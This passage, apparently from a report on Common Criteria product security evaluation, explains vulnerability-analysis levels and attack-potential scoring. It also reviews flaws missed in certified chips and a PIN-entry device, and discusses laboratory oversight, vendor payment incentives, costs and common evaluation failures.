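| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the functional specification, design and security architecture | Unstructured guessing from the documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also a sample of the source code or hardware design | Focus on parts that worried them earlier | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | All the design evidence, including the code | A method planned in advance | Moderate |
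| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

Evaluations against profiles like the American ones normally include only shallow testing. Patel describes a search of public sources followed by tests against a basic attacker, which matches AVA_VAN.1. At that level, evaluators skip the guessing from design documents in step 3.

He also points out that the laboratory needs to know a component's name to search public sources for its flaws. If nobody tells the laboratory that the router contains an outdated encryption library, it won't look up that library's known flaws. Common Criteria now requires a list of third-party components from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, but its requirements for AVA_VAN.1 include no such list. The omission is awkward because AVA_VAN.1, the shallowest level, relies most on these searches.

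Security chips are usually evaluated at the high end of the vulnerability analysis scale. For example, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) certified a family of Infineon security controllers at EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5.

### Adding up the points

Evaluators compare an attack with the claimed attacker by giving the attack points for five factors. An attack that requires more gets more points.

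| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
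| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total determines which levels the product can still pass:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
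| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All |

A product passes a level only if the easiest successful attack, the one with the lowest total, scores at least the pass mark for that level. The pass mark is 10 for levels 1 and 2, 14 for level 3, 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. Evaluators must also look for combinations of weaknesses, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit.

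Motivation gets no points of its own. The manual discusses it at length but concludes that the probability of an attack is hard to derive from motivation except at the extremes.

### One attack, two verdicts

Suppose the evaluators discover that a malformed message lets an outsider get past the router's login. They score the attack as follows:

| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks, mostly to find the flaw | 4 |
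| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge | The public manual is enough | 0 |
| Opportunity | A few hours' access to the target, so easy | 1 |
| Equipment | A laptop and free software | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

Eight points is below every pass mark, so the router fails at any level until the company fixes the flaw.

Suppose a colleague thinks the attack needs an expert. Under the manual, a proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, whereas an expert also understands the underlying protocols and the techniques for devising new attacks. Either description could fit somebody who spends three weeks finding an unknown flaw in a login page. Rating the same attack as expert work raises the total to 11, so the router passes AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 but still fails AVA_VAN.3. Evaluators may also choose values between the listed ones, and giving expertise 5 points instead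 of the full 6 would still bring the total to the pass mark of 10.

The score also depends on the date. If somebody later publishes a tool that carries out the attack, a layman could use it within a day. The attack then gets no points for time or expertise, and its total falls to 1. A residual vulnerability can therefore become exploitable without any change to the product.

A worked example in the Common Criteria manual appears to score an attack one point too low. Users of a system choose pass numbers of four to six digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. In the worst case they all choose four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try 60 an hour without locking the terminal, and so needs about 42 hours on average. The manual scores the attack at 1 point, but by its own table the total should be 2, with one point for taking up to a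 week and another for "easy" access. The difference doesn't matter here because both totals are far below 10, but it could matter more in a case like our router, where only 3 points separated the two verdicts.

Common Criteria's manual says the point values are "not mathematically proven", and a certification body can impose a different scale for a particular technology. The points are still useful because evaluators have to record their judgement on each factor, so a certifier who doubts that an attack needs an expert can ask the evaluators to justify that judgement. Buyers cannot question the scores in this way, because the scores are in the private technical report.

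### Attacks on threats that nobody listed

Under the manual, evaluators look for weaknesses that can be used to violate the SFRs, and their report on each vulnerability must name the SFR that the product failed to meet. Evaluators can therefore catch a threat that the author left out only if the attack also violates an SFR that the author included for another reason.

For example, suppose our company leaves out both the threat of doctored updates and the SFR for trusted updates. An evaluator might still install doctored firmware that lets anyone log in. This would violate the SFR that requires the router to authenticate administrators, so the evaluator would have good grounds to fail the router unless an assumption ruled the attack out.

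A deeper search would not help if the attack breaks no SFR. For example, if a router leaks leftover data and no SFR covers such leaks, a laboratory testing at AVA_VAN.5 might understand the leak better, but the leak would still not count against the product.

### Five flaws in certified chips

The failures below are a harder test of the system than a router flaw would be, because security chips tend to get the deepest analysis. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) traced the first four failures through public certification documents. For TPM-Fail, Minerva and Titan, the time unseen starts in the year of an affected certificate named in that paper, so the flaws may be older. A plus sign after an EAL means the vendor added assurance requirements to the standard package.

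| Case | Certificate level | Kind of flaw | Time unseen | Inside the evaluated scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | EAL 5+ for chips | RSA keys with a hidden pattern | At least 5 years | Yes, the certified chip's title named the library |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | High, number not given | Signing time leaked the key | About 1 year | Apparently, since certificates list affected firmware |
| Minerva (2019) | High, number not given | Signing time leaked the key | About 10 years | Partly, through a separately certified toolbox |
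| Titan (2021) | High, number not given | Electromagnetic signals leaked the key | About 11 years | Yes, the library had a certificate |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Up to EAL 6+ for the chip family | Signing leaked the key | 14 years | Apparently, since some products needed updated software to be recertified |

The ROCA flaw was in a library that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a common encryption and signature method. It was present in certified devices from at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, the disclosure by CRoCS, the research group that found it. *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, points out that an attacker needed only the public key and some computing time to work out the private key. The flaw also affected other certified products, including Estonian identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates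 directly to the flaw and found 119 more that refer to those, although a reference does not always mean that one product contains the other.

The other four cases are side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from information a device leaks while it computes. In TPM-Fail, the leak was the time taken to sign data by a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys inside a computer. The original researchers named one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware versions.

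Minerva shows how a flaw can arise when one certified product uses another. A smartcard certified in 2012 used a cryptographic toolbox that had its own certificate from 2009. The toolbox's Security Target described both secure and fast functions, and disclosed that the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure power consumption. The smartcard probably used the fast functions by mistake, and its evaluators apparently did not notice. A rule in the 2022 edition of the CEM might have helped. If an SFR depends on both components, the developer must test it on the finished product, and the laboratory must check that the developer's tests cover it. The manual gives resistance to side channels as one example.

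NinjaLab, the security company that discovered the EUCLEAK attack, demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a widely used login token with an Infineon chip. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche quotes a marketing claim that the chip family enables certification up to EAL 6+. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) recounts how NCC Group, another security company, took up a request in late 2024 to duplicate the attack.

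### Whether laboratories could have found them

Defenders of certification can fairly argue that a laboratory with limited time cannot promise to find new cryptanalytic attacks. Patel similarly argues that the CEM can require evaluators to search, guess and test, but no work unit can give them a method for finding an unknown flaw.

This defence fits ROCA best. Recovering the keys required a factoring method that its discoverers published as new research, and the CEM excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm from AVA_VAN. However, the weakness was in how Infineon's library generated keys rather than in RSA itself, and the CEM leaves the correctness of the implementation to design review and functional testing. The keys would probably have passed ordinary functional tests. But anyone who knew the pattern could recognise an affected product from its public keys, so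 a laboratory that studied a large sample might have noticed something odd, even without knowing how to exploit it.

The defence is weaker for the side-channel cases. These attacks took skill, but side channels are familiar, and Common Criteria lists timing, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions among the leaks evaluators should consider. The laboratories used earlier editions of the criteria, but the 2009 toolbox shows that vendors already knew about the problem. Evaluators at the top levels also see the source code, whereas NinjaLab's researchers had to work out Infineon's method from an open card with a similar chip.

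NinjaLab reports that the flaw it found went undetected in about 80 of the highest-level evaluations, but there may have been far fewer than 80 separate searches for it. Under the current manual, a component's certificate serves as confirmation that the component has no exploitable vulnerabilities within its own Security Target. If the earlier evaluations worked similarly, many of the laboratory teams may have relied on somebody else's analysis of the same library. This saves much duplicate work, but one missed flaw can then pass into dozens of certified products.

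heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by BSI apparently had the EUCLEAK weakness and met the criteria again only with updated software. They would not have needed the update to pass if the attack had been beyond the claimed attacker. This is evidence against the possibility that the laboratories saw the weakness and judged it too difficult for that attacker.

Defenders also argue that certification removes easy-to-find flaws. Outsiders can hardly check this, because laboratories find such flaws before certification and report them privately. Patel thinks even a shallow search reliably catches known flaws in third-party components if the vendor discloses what the product contains. He acknowledges that vulnerability analysis is the part of evaluation he has least experience with, and he also cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip.

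Janovsky and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that among certified products other than smartcards, those with higher AVA_VAN levels had less severe published flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The difference may not come from the evaluators' attacks, since vendors that aim for a high level may build more carefully.

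## Laboratories, fees and oversight

Our router can pass or fail depending on whether an evaluator decides that an attack requires proficient or expert skill. The buyer never sees the score and has to trust a laboratory that the vendor chose and paid. Other organisations license the laboratory and review its work, but critics and defenders disagree about whether this oversight is strict enough to outweigh the vendor's influence.

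### Who checks the laboratory

A laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A national accreditation body assesses its competence. Because the standard covers a wide range of testing, ENISA has published additional requirements for laboratories that work under the EUCC.

A laboratory that evaluates products at the assurance level "high", which covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, also needs authorisation from a national authority under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The authority holds interviews and reviews at least one pilot evaluation, but it can later renew the authorisation without another pilot. *System Evaluation and Assurance* warns that laboratories deteriorate when key staff leave or their skills fall behind the technology, and a renewal without a new pilot could miss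 this.

The certification body then reviews each evaluation. Before issuing a European certificate, it must check that the technical report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the criteria correctly. It needs its own authorisation for the level "high". At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, laboratories must normally follow agreed methods, which exist for smartcards, for hardware with a protective enclosure and for a few listed profiles. These methods probably don't cover an ordinary router, so the national authority would have to approve a method for it as an exception.

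Certification bodies also assess one another. At least every five years, experts from certification bodies in at least two EU countries examine each body that issues "high" certificates. They normally visit in person and analyse at least two of its evaluations. The body under assessment lists the products to choose from, and the list must cover its whole technical scope. If the body does not fix the problems the experts find, the European Cybersecurity Certification Group can publish a negative opinion. Under the peer assessment rules, such an opinion does not automatically end the body's authorisation.

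National authorities must also sample at least 4 percent of certificates every year. If they sampled at random and every certificate ran for the usual maximum of five years, they would check about 18 percent of certificates at least once (1 − 0.96⁵). They choose by risk instead, which should find more problems. But the original certification body carries out the additional review with help from the original laboratory, so the two could easily repeat an earlier mistake.

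The European rules on impartiality mostly deal with conflicts other than the vendor's fee. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC scheme* (2024) cites a recital requiring independent entities to carry out testing and certification. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, in a passage reproduced by Prighter, bans laboratories and certification bodies from activities that may conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy. The ban should prevent a European repeat of the Windows 2000 evaluation, in which SAIC both prepared the Security Target and evaluated the product. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024), the accreditation requirements needed revising to clarify what independence and impartiality mean. The regulation now refers to a newer version of these requirements, but it still lets vendors choose and pay their laboratories.

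The regulation is more demanding about Protection Profiles. Only a public body may certify one, unless the national authority approves another certification body for that profile. The laboratory must also evaluate whether the profile is "complete, consistent, technically sound and effective" for its intended use. This goes beyond the CEM, which has no work unit for finding missing threats. The European Commission gives no method for judging completeness, so laboratories might not change what they do. But a European certifier who notices that a router profile omits the threat of tampered updates now has a legal basis for objecting.

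### The vendor chooses and pays

The original plan for evaluating computers gave control to the party that would depend on the result. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace this plan to the Ware report of 1970, which a task force chaired by Willis Ware wrote for the US Department of Defense. The report recommended that experts acting for a "Responsible Authority" inspect and test any computer that processed classified information. This authority, the head of the agency responsible for running the system, would decide how long and how thoroughly the experts tested.

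The Ware report also recommended certifying each installation separately, covering its equipment, staff procedures and physical safeguards. For our router, somebody would have checked the lock on the equipment room. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Common Criteria certifies only the design.

Taxpayers paid for the NSA's Orange Book evaluations. ITSEC made vendors pay instead, partly to save public money and partly to create a competitive market. The Common Criteria kept this arrangement, which *System Evaluation and Assurance* calls "a pernicious innovation".

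Anderson and Fuloria explain why this matters with an economic model. In it, a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer $1,500. Owners of reliable cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon almost all the cars on the market are lemons. A trustworthy certificate would solve the problem by letting buyers identify the reliable cars.

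A certificate has to cost less to obtain for a good product than for a bad one. Let *v* be the extra income a vendor expects from having a certificate, and let *g* and *b* be the costs of getting one for a good and a bad product. The certificate separates the two products only if *g* < *v* < *b*. A lenient laboratory lowers *b*, because the vendor of a bad product no longer has to repair it first. If *b* falls below *v*, both vendors buy certificates and buyers can't use them to tell the products apart. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites with a commercial privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites.

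Applied to laboratories, the argument has five steps:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory | This is how the schemes work | Shown |
| Vendors look for a laboratory that is cheap, quick or undemanding | Incentives and a few individual cases | Mostly inferred |
| Laboratories lower their standards to get business | Murdoch and colleagues report that strict laboratories complain of losing customers | Inferred, with no names or figures |
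| Authorities do not punish lax laboratories enough to stop this | The critics knew of no revoked licence by 2012 | Partly shown |
| Certified products are less secure as a result | Flaws in products that passed | Inferred |

The best single piece of evidence for the second step comes from a profile for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments considered the French proposals for these devices insecure. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the French side wrote a relaxed profile and sent it to a British laboratory that knew nothing about smartcards and was unaware that its own government opposed the profile. Britain then had to accept the result or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted. If this account is accurate, the sponsor gained by choosing the laboratory. The account doesn't show that the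 laboratory knowingly lowered its standards.

Vendors can choose a country as well as a laboratory, and some of atsec's customers got onto the American list through Sweden's scheme. But a vendor might use a foreign scheme because it is faster, or because the laboratory already knows the product, so we can't tell from these choices whether one scheme is more lenient than another.

The last step is the hardest to establish. It would require comparing products evaluated by vendor-paid laboratories with similar products evaluated by buyer-paid ones, and the critics have no such comparison. Laboratories missed side-channel flaws in smartcard chips, but a laboratory working for the buyer might have missed them too.

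### The PIN-entry device

The critics' main evidence is a study of the devices on which British shoppers enter their bank card PINs. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for under $20 each.

Both devices had passed an evaluation for Visa, which required them to meet one of four conditions. One condition was that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. The Protection Profile for that evaluation required the device either to have a high probability of detecting added PIN-tapping equipment or to respond automatically so that the attack did no harm.

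The devices protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well. But the PIN and the card details travelled between card and device without encryption, and together they were enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card. On the Ingenico, the researchers tapped this connection with a bent paperclip, through a compartment in the back that shop staff could open, and left no visible marks. On the Dione they used a needle. For a BBC programme, they also recorded a journalist's PIN and card details in a London shop, with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner, and did not set off the tamper detection.

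APACS replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods, and it left the devices in service. Its reply might be a reasonable view of the overall fraud risk, but it does not show that the Ingenico device met its protection profile.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson also asked who had evaluated the devices. They report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS and Verifone, which made the Dione, refused to name the laboratories or release the reports. Ingenico did not reply. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that acted as the national certification body, then explained that the Ingenico had never been certified under the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for APACS, but no Common Criteria certification body had reviewed the work. GCHQ did not object to the description "Common Criteria Evaluated", only to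 a false claim of certification. The two words are easy to confuse. Drimer and colleagues call the Ingenico certified under the Common Criteria in the summary at the top of their own page, and correct this further down.

No certification body was involved in evaluating the device, so the case is weaker evidence against the full scheme. Drimer and colleagues consider it a counterexample to GCHQ's argument that its involvement in each evaluation counteracts a race to the bottom, but the case fits that argument at least as well. It does show that a licensed laboratory could pass a device that clearly failed its requirements, and that outsiders could not hold the laboratory responsible because they didn't know its name.

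It is also unclear how much vendor funding contributed to this result. Drimer and colleagues include vendor-funded evaluations among the causes, whereas Anderson and Fuloria describe APACS as the sponsor. The banks had their own reason to want a pass, because they saved perhaps a dollar on each of 70 million accounts by issuing cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN.

The profile may have been impossible to satisfy. Drimer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a thin circuit board inside the card slot, although they had not built one. They doubt that any small, cheap device could prevent this. In that case, the people who wrote the profile share the blame, but a laboratory that finds a requirement impossible to meet should still fail the product.

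### Licences, rejected work and slow governments

The schemes' designers knew that vendors might look for an easy laboratory, so they made it possible for a bad laboratory to lose its licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no case in which this had happened, and Murdoch and colleagues repeated the point in 2012. Their statement is now fourteen years old and covers only cases they had heard of. If a laboratory gave up its licence under pressure, that might not be recorded as a revocation.

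Still, authorities have reasons to hesitate before removing a laboratory. Buyers may lose confidence in every certificate it worked on, and the business may go to another country. Under a European Commission regulation, when a laboratory breaks the rules, the national authority must identify the certificates that may be affected and can ask a different laboratory to repeat evaluation work. The certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. The regulation has applied only since February 2025, so it is too early to know whether authorities will use this procedure against an established laboratory.

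A licence also gives the agency that issues it some influence over the laboratory. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a trial of encryption for the British health service. GCHQ favoured a British product that gave the authorities access to the keys. The rival Danish product worked and the British one did not, but a licensed laboratory reported the opposite. Ross Anderson, who wrote the chapter, is a determined critic of the scheme and can only guess at the laboratory's motives. If he is right, stricter control by the licensing agency would not have made this laboratory more honest.

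Defenders also argue that certification bodies reject poor work. They have the power to do so, and the certifier who got a vendor to expand its TOE boundary shows that they sometimes use it. It is difficult to say how often, because the European rules do not require certification bodies to publish how many evaluations they reject or send back, and a product that fails doesn't appear on the list. A scheme could publish these numbers without naming any vendor.

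The defence that government laboratories were slow is better documented. A product was usually one or two generations behind the market by the time its Orange Book evaluation ended. Even Murdoch and colleagues accept that the move to commercial laboratories made economic sense.

But the buyer can pay someone else to do the evaluation. NASA hires private contractors to check software for crewed spaceflight under a programme called Independent Verification and Validation. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the contractor is a competitor of the company that built the system, and its pay depends on how many bugs it finds. This gives the contractor an incentive to search thoroughly, although it might also report trivial bugs.

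This works best when there is a single buyer. A router may have thousands, and no department would want to pay for an evaluation that benefits all the others. When the vendor pays, it can spread the cost across its customers through the price. A scheme could keep that advantage by collecting the vendor's fee and assigning the laboratory itself. Murdoch and colleagues similarly suggest that manufacturers perhaps should not have a free choice of laboratory where people other than the system's owner rely on a certificate. Drimer and colleagues propose a reward for outsiders who find a vulnerability in equipment that the public is forced to use. The reward would be $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL 3 and $100,000 at EAL 4, so a lenient evaluation could become expensive for whoever has to pay the reward.

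### What outsiders can read

The Ware report did not discuss publishing the results. As Murdoch and colleagues explain, a single authority was responsible for the system, so it could read the evaluation report. Card payments involve banks, shops, manufacturers and customers, and one of them has to bear the loss from a fraud. Banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence that a customer must have been careless or dishonest, often without disclosing the reports. When the reports are withheld, the customer's expert cannot find out what the laboratory tested.

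APACS and GCHQ also gave the researchers contradictory answers about publication. APACS knew of no credible scheme that published its evaluation reports, while GCHQ said that the Common Criteria required it. They may have meant different documents, because the Common Criteria publishes the certification body's report but not the laboratory's. Under the EUCC, access works like this:

| Document | Who can read it |
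|---|---|
| Certificate and its current status | Anyone |
| Certification report | Anyone |
| Security Target | Anyone, sometimes with proprietary details removed |
| Peer assessment report on a certification body | Anyone, with sensitive details removed |
| Evaluation technical report | The laboratory and the certification body, with relevant information passed on when another product builds on this one |

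The certification report for a European certificate must name the laboratory and its subcontractors, so nobody could withhold the laboratory's identity as APACS did. It must also summarise the threats and policies, state the assumptions and give the exact settings the evaluators used. The test results and attack scores can stay in the technical report. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report on residual vulnerabilities would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing how strictly two laboratories score similar attacks.

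The vendor may remove proprietary information from the public Security Target. It must not shorten the threats, policies and assumptions where readers need them to understand the scope, and it must publish all the objectives and requirements. However, the European Commission lets vendors edit the rationale, the argument that the objectives and requirements are sufficient. A buyer will therefore see that our router company listed the threat of a doctored update and chose a requirement for it, but may not see its full explanation of why that requirement is enough.

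## What evaluation costs and what the paperwork buys

Vendors and laboratories negotiate prices privately, so published cost figures are rare, and most are about twenty years old. Many also combine the laboratory's fee with the cost of the vendor's own work on the design documents, manuals and test evidence that the laboratory examines.

### The fee and the preparation

The most detailed fee figures date from October 2004, when an official named Schaffer defended the American scheme against complaints about cost. According to a report archived on SecLists, laboratories had told the scheme that an EAL 2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and an EAL 4 evaluation $300,000 to $750,000. The difference was partly due to product size, since the EAL 4 example was operating systems, which are much larger than the firewalls, routers and similar products given as EAL 2 examples.

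The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, examined the scheme soon afterwards. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) gives laboratories' cost and duration ranges for EAL 2 to EAL 4 only as charts. The charts' scales end at $350,000 and 25 months, which suggests an upper limit for the sample but not a typical cost. Cost also depended on the product's design, since evaluators might have less to examine if a few modules performed all the security functions.

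Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months, on average, to complete the documents before testing could begin. GAO does not estimate what this work cost. If our router company had assigned two engineers to it full time, each costing $150,000 a year, their six months would have cost $150,000, about as much as the laboratory's fee.

Preparation also helps explain why people disagree about how long an evaluation takes. Vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, whereas laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing the tests. In 2004 our company might have needed six months for documents and another four to six for testing, so it would have counted about a year and the laboratory about five months.

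The table also includes two press reports from 2007 (GCN's *Symantec* and a column by Jackson in *The Common Criteria*) and a recent estimate by Patel.

| Year and scheme | Level | Cost | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, US | EAL 2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | Laboratory testing | SecLists |
| 2004, US | EAL 4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | Laboratory testing | SecLists |
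| 2006, US | Not given | Not given | About 6 months | The vendor's documents | GAO |
| 2007, US | Not given | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Up to a year | Evaluation by the laboratory | GCN |
| 2007, scheme not given | Not given | $250,000 | 2 years | A typical evaluation, costs not separated | Jackson |
| 2026, general | Not given | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Months to years | Costs not separated | Patel |

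All the rows except the last are out of date, because NIAP has since dropped EALs and prices have generally risen. Patel took the last row's figure from Janovsky and colleagues rather than measuring it anew. Binti Jeffridin presented newer data on Malaysia's scheme, MyCC, at the 2025 International Common Criteria Conference. Patel cites the talk when discussing the cost of failed evaluations but does not repeat its figures.

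Governments pay too, because they have to review the laboratories' work. In fiscal year 2005 NIAP lost about ten reviewers, and each replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. By February 2006 NIAP had 142 products in evaluation. It told GAO that it would seek legislation to recover its review costs.

The evaluation laboratory atsec wrote in 2013 that lower cost comes from less work, which means less scrutiny and less assurance. A laboratory has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is right about work that finds flaws. Shortening a document that nobody uses, however, would save money without reducing assurance.

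### What buyers and vendors got for it

Shostack's *Common Criteria* also quotes Schaffer as reporting in 2004 that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of products and led vendors to add or extend security features in about 40 percent. Every product evaluated up to then had passed. Evaluators report flaws to the vendor, who can fix them before the verdict, which makes the perfect pass rate less suspicious. But the vendor can instead remove the flawed feature from the scope of the evaluation, and the customer may still receive it.

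NIAP officials told GAO that nearly all evaluated products had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors, so the average seems to be the officials' estimate. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary numbers, and the Department of Defense agreed.

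Federal agencies mostly valued the scheme as a help with purchasing. Of 18 agencies, 15 reported benefits. Eleven said evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy, and nine mentioned thorough and accurate documentation. Ten complained that the listed products were not the latest versions.

Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. If so, the benefit could extend to products that were never evaluated. However, GAO had chosen leading companies, and other vendors may have been less satisfied. Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations at a security company, studied 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005. Jackson reports that only 30 percent of the vendors had more than one product evaluated. Of those that had taken part since 2002, 49 percent appeared to have dropped out, even after Smith allowed for mergers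 and business failures. Smith still believed that evaluations made products more secure, but he thought vendors were leaving because they doubted that the certificate was worth its price.

### The dispute of 2007

Wesley Higaki, Symantec's director of product certifications, told GCN in May 2007 that the scheme was "just a procurement hurdle". He complained that laboratories asked how a vendor managed its source code and delivered its CDs, but not whether it searched the code for vulnerabilities. A vendor also had to describe the finished product in its Security Target, so it often couldn't write that document until halfway through development. Some government customers installed the certified version and upgraded it minutes later.

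Higaki wanted a more general Security Target that vendors could write earlier, and admitted that some people would see this as lowering the quality of the scheme. In GCN's *Under attack* (August 2007), NIAP director Audrey Dale rejected the idea because NIAP wanted to evaluate finished products. Her objection was reasonable, since a vaguer document would give evaluators less to test.

GAO's summary of the assurance levels includes independent testing even at EAL 1. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, therefore went too far when he told GCN that evaluators were "testing the paperwork" and not the product at all. Paller said he would accept an evaluation that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but not one that cost millions. None of the fees in the table reaches a million dollars, although a large vendor's total might if it included the cost of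 its own staff.

In the same article, Shapiro, the critic of the Windows 2000 certificate, said he thought the scheme was sound but not cost-effective, because a buyer could have confidence in the specification but not in the code that implemented it. He wanted the evidence, including source code, to be public so that customers could confirm the results. He also claimed that vendors were going to a second evaluator when the first would not give them what they wanted, but he did not name any of these vendors.

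Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, answered the critics in October 2007 in GCN's *In defense of common criteria*. Every vendor says its product is secure, she argued, so customers benefit when a third party checks. To pass, a vendor has to show that its development process is secure and repeatable, though it can start at a low level and improve. The Common Criteria also let one evaluation replace the separate ones that vendors used to do for the same product in different countries. She suspected that many critics had never experienced those separate evaluations.

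She also answered Higaki's complaint about searching code, saying that automated tools found at most half of the common security defects and that one with many false alarms could waste thousands of hours. She was open to requiring such tools at lower levels if somebody validated them first. She conceded that the Common Criteria organisation was slow to change and not transparent enough.

Higaki and Davidson may both have described their own companies accurately. Oracle could get its database evaluated in about six months, and the delay had not put customers off. Symantec sold security products that needed frequent updates against new attacks, so the same delay would have harmed its customers more. Oracle also had experience with evaluations, and laboratories told GAO that later evaluations are faster and cheaper if a vendor keeps its documents up to date. A newcomer with a fast-changing product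 therefore faces a slower, more expensive evaluation, and the delay does its customers more harm.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel's October 2026 paper is the fullest public account from inside a laboratory. He draws on his experience as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, as well as the standard, published profiles, Security Targets, certification reports and earlier research. He leaves out confidential client information and makes no claims about how common each failure is.

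Patel sorts the failures into nine classes. The last column shows whether public records support each class on their own or mainly back up what he knows from laboratory practice.

| Class | What goes wrong | Main cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 Scope | The TOE boundary is too broad, too narrow or full of delegated functions | The vendor sets the scope before checking what evidence it can produce | Public records |
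| E2 Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile demands | The vendor picks a profile for market access without comparing it with the product | Public records |
| E3 Requirement coverage | The product does not do what the Security Target claims | The vendor copies old claims or specification sheets | Practice |
| E4 Assurance evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | People treat evidence as a by-product | Practice |
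| E5 Cryptography | The vendor cannot prove claims about algorithms, randomness or deleted keys | Key parts come from other companies | Public records |
| E6 Test coverage | Tests reach less of the product than buyers assume | The design makes some behaviour hard to test | Practice |
| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers imagine a deeper search than the rules require | The method limits the search | Public records |
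| E8 Guidance | The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration | Authors write it away from the device | Practice |
| E9 Later changes | The product and its settings move on after certification | The certificate covers one moment | Public records |

Patel traces seven of the nine classes to decisions the vendor controls, and the other two, E7 and E9, to the evaluation model itself. This is useful to vendors because most of the remedies take little work. Comparing a product with its profile before signing a contract takes "a spreadsheet and a week of one engineer's time", while a vendor that discovers the gap later may have to wait for new firmware.

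The count of seven is weaker evidence of who is to blame. Patel included a failure only if a product team could have prevented it, among other tests, so the list was likely to skew towards vendor failures. He also counts E4 among the seven, although he attributes half of that problem to poor record-keeping by laboratories. And because he does not measure how often each class occurs, the other two classes might cause more harm than the seven combined.

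### When a document counts as evidence

Patel finds that in most of the classes, the document describes one product and the vendor ships a slightly different one. This suggests treating a document as evidence if it makes a falsifiable claim about the shipped product and someone other than its author has checked that claim, rather than judging it by its length or price.

Suppose our router's Security Target lists twelve combinations of encryption algorithms. The evaluator connects to the router, tries them one at a time and finds that only nine work. The list was worth writing because testing it exposed the error. If nobody had tried the connections, the list would have had no value, and a buyer could not have known that from reading it.

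The source code records that Higaki dismissed can also pass this test. They should show that the firmware on the test bench is the version named on the certificate. If they give a version number but don't link it to the firmware file the laboratory received, the evaluators may have tested different firmware. Higaki was right that the records don't replace a search for vulnerabilities, because even good records can't show that the code has none.

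An accurate certificate for an encryption library may not apply to the router that uses it, because it covers the library on a different processor or predates a patch in the router's firmware. A manual is easier to check, because the evaluator has to follow it. Patel describes instructions that end in a factory reset and settings that disappear when the device restarts. The vendor could find both problems by giving a new device and the draft manual to someone who worked on neither.

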